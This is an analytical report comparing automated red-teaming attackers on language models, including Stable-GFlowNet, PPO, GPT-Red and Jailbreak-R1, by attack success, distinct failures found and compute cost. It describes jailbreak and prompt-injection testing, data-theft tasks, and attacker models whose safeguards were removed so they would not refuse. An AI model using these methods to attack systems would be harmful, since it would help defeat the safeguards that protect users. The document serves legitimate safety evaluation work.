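Kwon and colleagues' tests of Stable-GFlowNet address the question more directly because they count different attacks. Each attacker submitted 1,024 prompts to the same target, Qwen2.5-1.5B. "Unique attacks" are clusters of similar successful prompts, and their number depends heavily on the clustering method. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that here rewards only success, apart from a bonus for randomness. The figures are averages of three runs, and the last column is successes divided by unique attacks.

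| Attacker | ASR | Successes | Unique attacks | Successes per unique attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 939 | 3 | 313 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 | 54 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 677 | 33 | 21 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 | 7 |
| In-context learning | 2.5% | 26 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 | 1.0 |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet have almost the same attack success rate, but Stable-GFlowNet found about 45 times as many unique attacks. PPO also found fewer unique attacks than in-context learning, even though PPO's success rate was 36 times higher. Nearly all of PPO's successes repeated failures it had already found.

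The figures for Rainbow Teaming, which give 21 successes per unique attack, are probably wrong. The appendix lists 38 successes, which would mean about 1.2 per unique attack. That lower figure fits better with Kwon and colleagues' description of the method's success rate as low, and with the rate of only 2.3% they found using a different judge.

### Comparing equal numbers of successes

In-context learning and Jailbreak-R1 look the least repetitive in the last column, partly because they had so few successes. An attacker's first success is always unique, and repeats become more common as successes accumulate. Suppose an attacker uses five families equally often. After two successes, it has used 1.8 families on average, which gives 1.1 successes per family. After 100 successes, it has almost certainly used all five, which gives 20 per family and makes it look 18 times as repetitive, even though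 its behaviour hasn't changed.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. They solve it with rarefaction, which calculates how many species the larger sample would contain if it were cut down at random to the size of the smaller one. For attacks, let M be the total number of successes, Mᵢ the number in cluster i, and m the size of the smaller sample:

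expected clusters = Σ [1 − C(M − Mᵢ, m) / C(M, m)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the smaller sample misses cluster i. If ten successes fall into clusters of six, three and one, two of them chosen at random will cover 1.6 clusters on average.

Kwon and colleagues don't give the cluster sizes, so the totals only set a range for the expected number of unique attacks. The number is highest if all the clusters are the same size and lowest if one cluster holds everything except a single attack in each of the others. If Stable-GFlowNet's successes were cut to 26, the number in-context learning had, it would have between 5 and 24 unique attacks. In-context learning had 21, so either method could be more varied. The older GFlowNet would have at most 14 and PPO at most three, so both are more repetitive than in-context learning.

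The comparison with Jailbreak-R1 is clearer. If Stable-GFlowNet's results were cut down to 75 successes, they would include at most about 59 unique attacks, compared with Jailbreak-R1's 75. So Jailbreak-R1's successes are more varied, even though Stable-GFlowNet found more unique attacks from the same number of prompts.

Going by these results, a developer who can send only 1,024 prompts should choose Stable-GFlowNet. Rarefaction shows how much each attacker repeats itself, which affects how much it is likely to gain from a longer run. But it ignores how many prompts each success takes, so a developer shouldn't use it alone to choose a method.

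### Costs missing from the 1,024 prompts

Training Stable-GFlowNet took about 25,600 prompts in addition to the 1,024 in the comparison, going by the appendix's settings of about 64 new prompts in each of 400 steps. Each run took 2 to 2.5 hours on four graphics cards. In-context learning needed no such training. With the same total of about 26,600 prompts, it would have had around 680 successes at its measured success rate, instead of 26.

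Nobody knows how many unique attacks those 680 successes would contain. If in-context learning kept finding new ones at even a quarter of its initial rate, it would end up with roughly 137, about the same as Stable-GFlowNet's 134. But it might stop finding new ones much sooner. Stable-GFlowNet must also have found some attacks during training that the table doesn't count. The results therefore show which attacker is better after training, but not whether the training was worthwhile.

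Kwon and colleagues also trained copies of the target on each attacker's prompts and attacked those copies with the other methods. The copy trained on the older GFlowNet's prompts was still vulnerable to 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, which made up 43 unique attacks. Only 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's prompts worked against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. This supports the claim that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks are broader, and it doesn't rely on clustering. In-context learning still found about five unique attacks against the copy trained on the older GFlowNet's prompts, while PPO averaged less than one.

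The attackers in these tests were small models, mostly with 1.5 billion parameters. Jailbreak-R1 is larger, at 8 billion, but Kwon and colleagues used the published version without training it on this target. They also chose the measure of unique attacks and designed the system that scored best on it. The ranking may not hold for attacks on a large commercial model.

### GPT-Red at equal queries and equal tokens

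The GPT-Red budget experiments use much stronger models, although they count successes rather than attack families. Wallace and colleagues compared sequential and independent attempts by the same untrained attacker to make a GPT-5-series target break its developer's instructions. The sequential attacker's advantage with the same number of queries therefore came from using feedback, not from training.

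For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker uses more compute than an independent attacker because it rereads its earlier attempts. Suppose each attempt adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the attacker reads the full record before each new attempt. Over 50 attempts, it would read about 2.5 million tokens of earlier material, which an independent attacker wouldn't read at all. Storing intermediate calculations reduces the compute needed for this rereading but doesn't eliminate it. If attacker compute is the limit, independent attempts may therefore do better than they appear to in the plot against queries.

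In the test on ten data-theft tasks, which measures the budget in attacker tokens, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding. Both attackers could choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. Each made three separate runs.

The plot of successes against tokens is close to a discovery curve, with each task counting as one distinct failure. It is good evidence that more tokens can't always make up for a weaker attacker, at least over the range tested. But with only ten tasks, it can't show how many attack families either model used, or whether GPT-Red would also have stalled on a longer list of tasks.

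The plot also leaves out the very large cost of training GPT-Red. If training costs T and the attacker works on k projects, each project's share is:

cost per project = T / k + cost of running the attacker

For one set of ten tasks, GPT-5.5 would almost certainly be cheaper than GPT-Red. OpenAI can spread the cost of training GPT-Red over many models and tests, so it may be good value for them. A smaller developer training a similar attacker for a single product couldn't spread the cost this way, so the training may not be worth it.

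### GPT-Red and human testers

Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection contest and GPT-5.1 as the target. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tests, and tended to run more of them.

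People may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss, as Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote. The comparison gave GPT-Red the scenarios in advance, so it couldn't measure the ability to generate new ones.

The human average is also a low standard for comparison. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that most contest entries may come from less experienced participants or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script. The average is therefore a poor measure of the best human testers, and a developer who hires a few experts is paying for work closer to that level.

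The number of attempts is a poor basis for comparing automated attackers with people, because an automated attacker may need far more attempts to find its first success and still find it sooner. Giving both the same amount of money or working time would be fairer, although a developer would then need to count the work of the engineers who built and run the automated system.

### A stronger attacker or more attempts

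GPT-5.5's stall suggests that a stronger attacker can help more than extra attempts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of attacker strength across more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the attacker models' safeguards so that none would refuse to attack, then ran four kinds of jailbreak on 50 harmful requests, allowing each jailbreak up to 25 attempts per request.

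They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average ASR rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the two constants are the medians across targets. If attacker and target have the same score, the predicted ASR is 31%. If the attacker scores 0.6 and the target 0.8, it is about 8%. Replacing that attacker with one that scores 0.7 raises it to 15%.

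Panfilov and colleagues kept the maximum number of attempts the same, so they did not compare this gain with the gain from more attempts. Under the power law for random variation, with the exponent of 0.28 estimated earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 8% to 15% would take roughly three times as many attempts. The stronger attacker would then be more cost-effective if each of its attempts cost less than about three times as much as the weaker attacker's. The exponent comes from a different attack and target, so the true figure could be quite different, but a developer could measure the effects of a stronger attacker and of more attempts on their own system.

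When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge that guided the PAIR attack, the attack success rate over all 25 attempts stayed nearly the same. Better judges only helped to pick the most promising single prompt. A developer who plans to check every reply afterwards can therefore use a cheap judge during the search.

MMLU-Pro is a rough guide to attacking ability. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so the difference between them came from specialised training, which a general test might not detect. Four early Llama models were also much harder to attack than their scores predicted. More importantly, a stronger attacker's higher attack success rate (ASR) may not mean that it finds more distinct failures. It could reach that rate with a single method, and Panfilov and colleagues didn't count methods.

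### The price of the next vulnerability

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* has some of the few published figures on how many more distinct failures extra prompts find. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, its system found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for an automated attacker called AdvPrompter, 18 for ready-made templates, 12 for three human experts, and 5 for random prompts.

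The team then varied the prompt limit. The system found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with 2,000, and 52 with no limit. Its reported efficiency, which appears to be vulnerabilities per 100 prompts, fell from 4.7 to 2.5 to 1.1. At 1.1, the unlimited run would have used about 4,700 prompts.

If these three results were points on one curve, the first thousand prompts would have yielded one vulnerability per 21 prompts, the second thousand one per 500, and the rest about one per 900. The unlimited run averaged about 91 prompts per vulnerability, far fewer than the last few vulnerabilities required. Doubling the prompts added only two vulnerabilities, while the choice of method made a difference of 24 or more at the same number of queries.

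Differences of two or three vulnerabilities could easily be due to chance, and the results come from separate runs. The team also designed the scoring rules. The figures fit the general prediction of diminishing returns but are weak evidence for the exact prices.

### The experiment that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published a plot of distinct failures against total compute, including training. Fair ASR and Risk Under Pressure have careful budgets but count only successes. Kwon and colleagues count unique attacks but leave out training compute. The AgentDojo experiment by Damianakis and Psounis comes closer by plotting successful techniques against attempts, but it compares two searches to a fixed catalogue and has no trained attacker.

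A suitable experiment would test every method on the same fixed target and the same list of attack goals, and would publish its rule for counting failures in advance. The methods should include plain repeated prompting, random variation, a quality-diversity search, a sequential attacker, and trained attackers with and without a reward for novelty. Each method's budget would cover all its computing, including training, discarded prompts and judging. Failures found during training would also count, since a developer can use them like any others.

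The researchers would then plot the number of confirmed distinct failures at budgets that double each time. Each method would need several runs, because one lucky discovery can change a small count. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced an attack would check a sample from each, and the researchers would record how long this took. They would also publish the size of every cluster, so others could compare the methods at equal numbers of successes and estimate how much each had left to find.

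Comparisons of methods should report how much their findings overlap. Suppose one method finds 40 failures and another finds 30, of which 25 are the same. A developer who has already run the first method would gain only five new failures from the second. A third method that finds 12 failures, all of them new, would be a better addition. Testing trained attackers on a second target would show how much of their training cost a developer could recover by reusing them.

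Running six methods five times each wouldn't be very expensive at the scale Kwon and colleagues used. One of their training runs took up to ten GPU-hours, so 30 runs at that rate would take about 300 GPU-hours, roughly three times what Damianakis and Psounis used for a single full sweep. Checking the attacks by hand would probably cost more than the computing.
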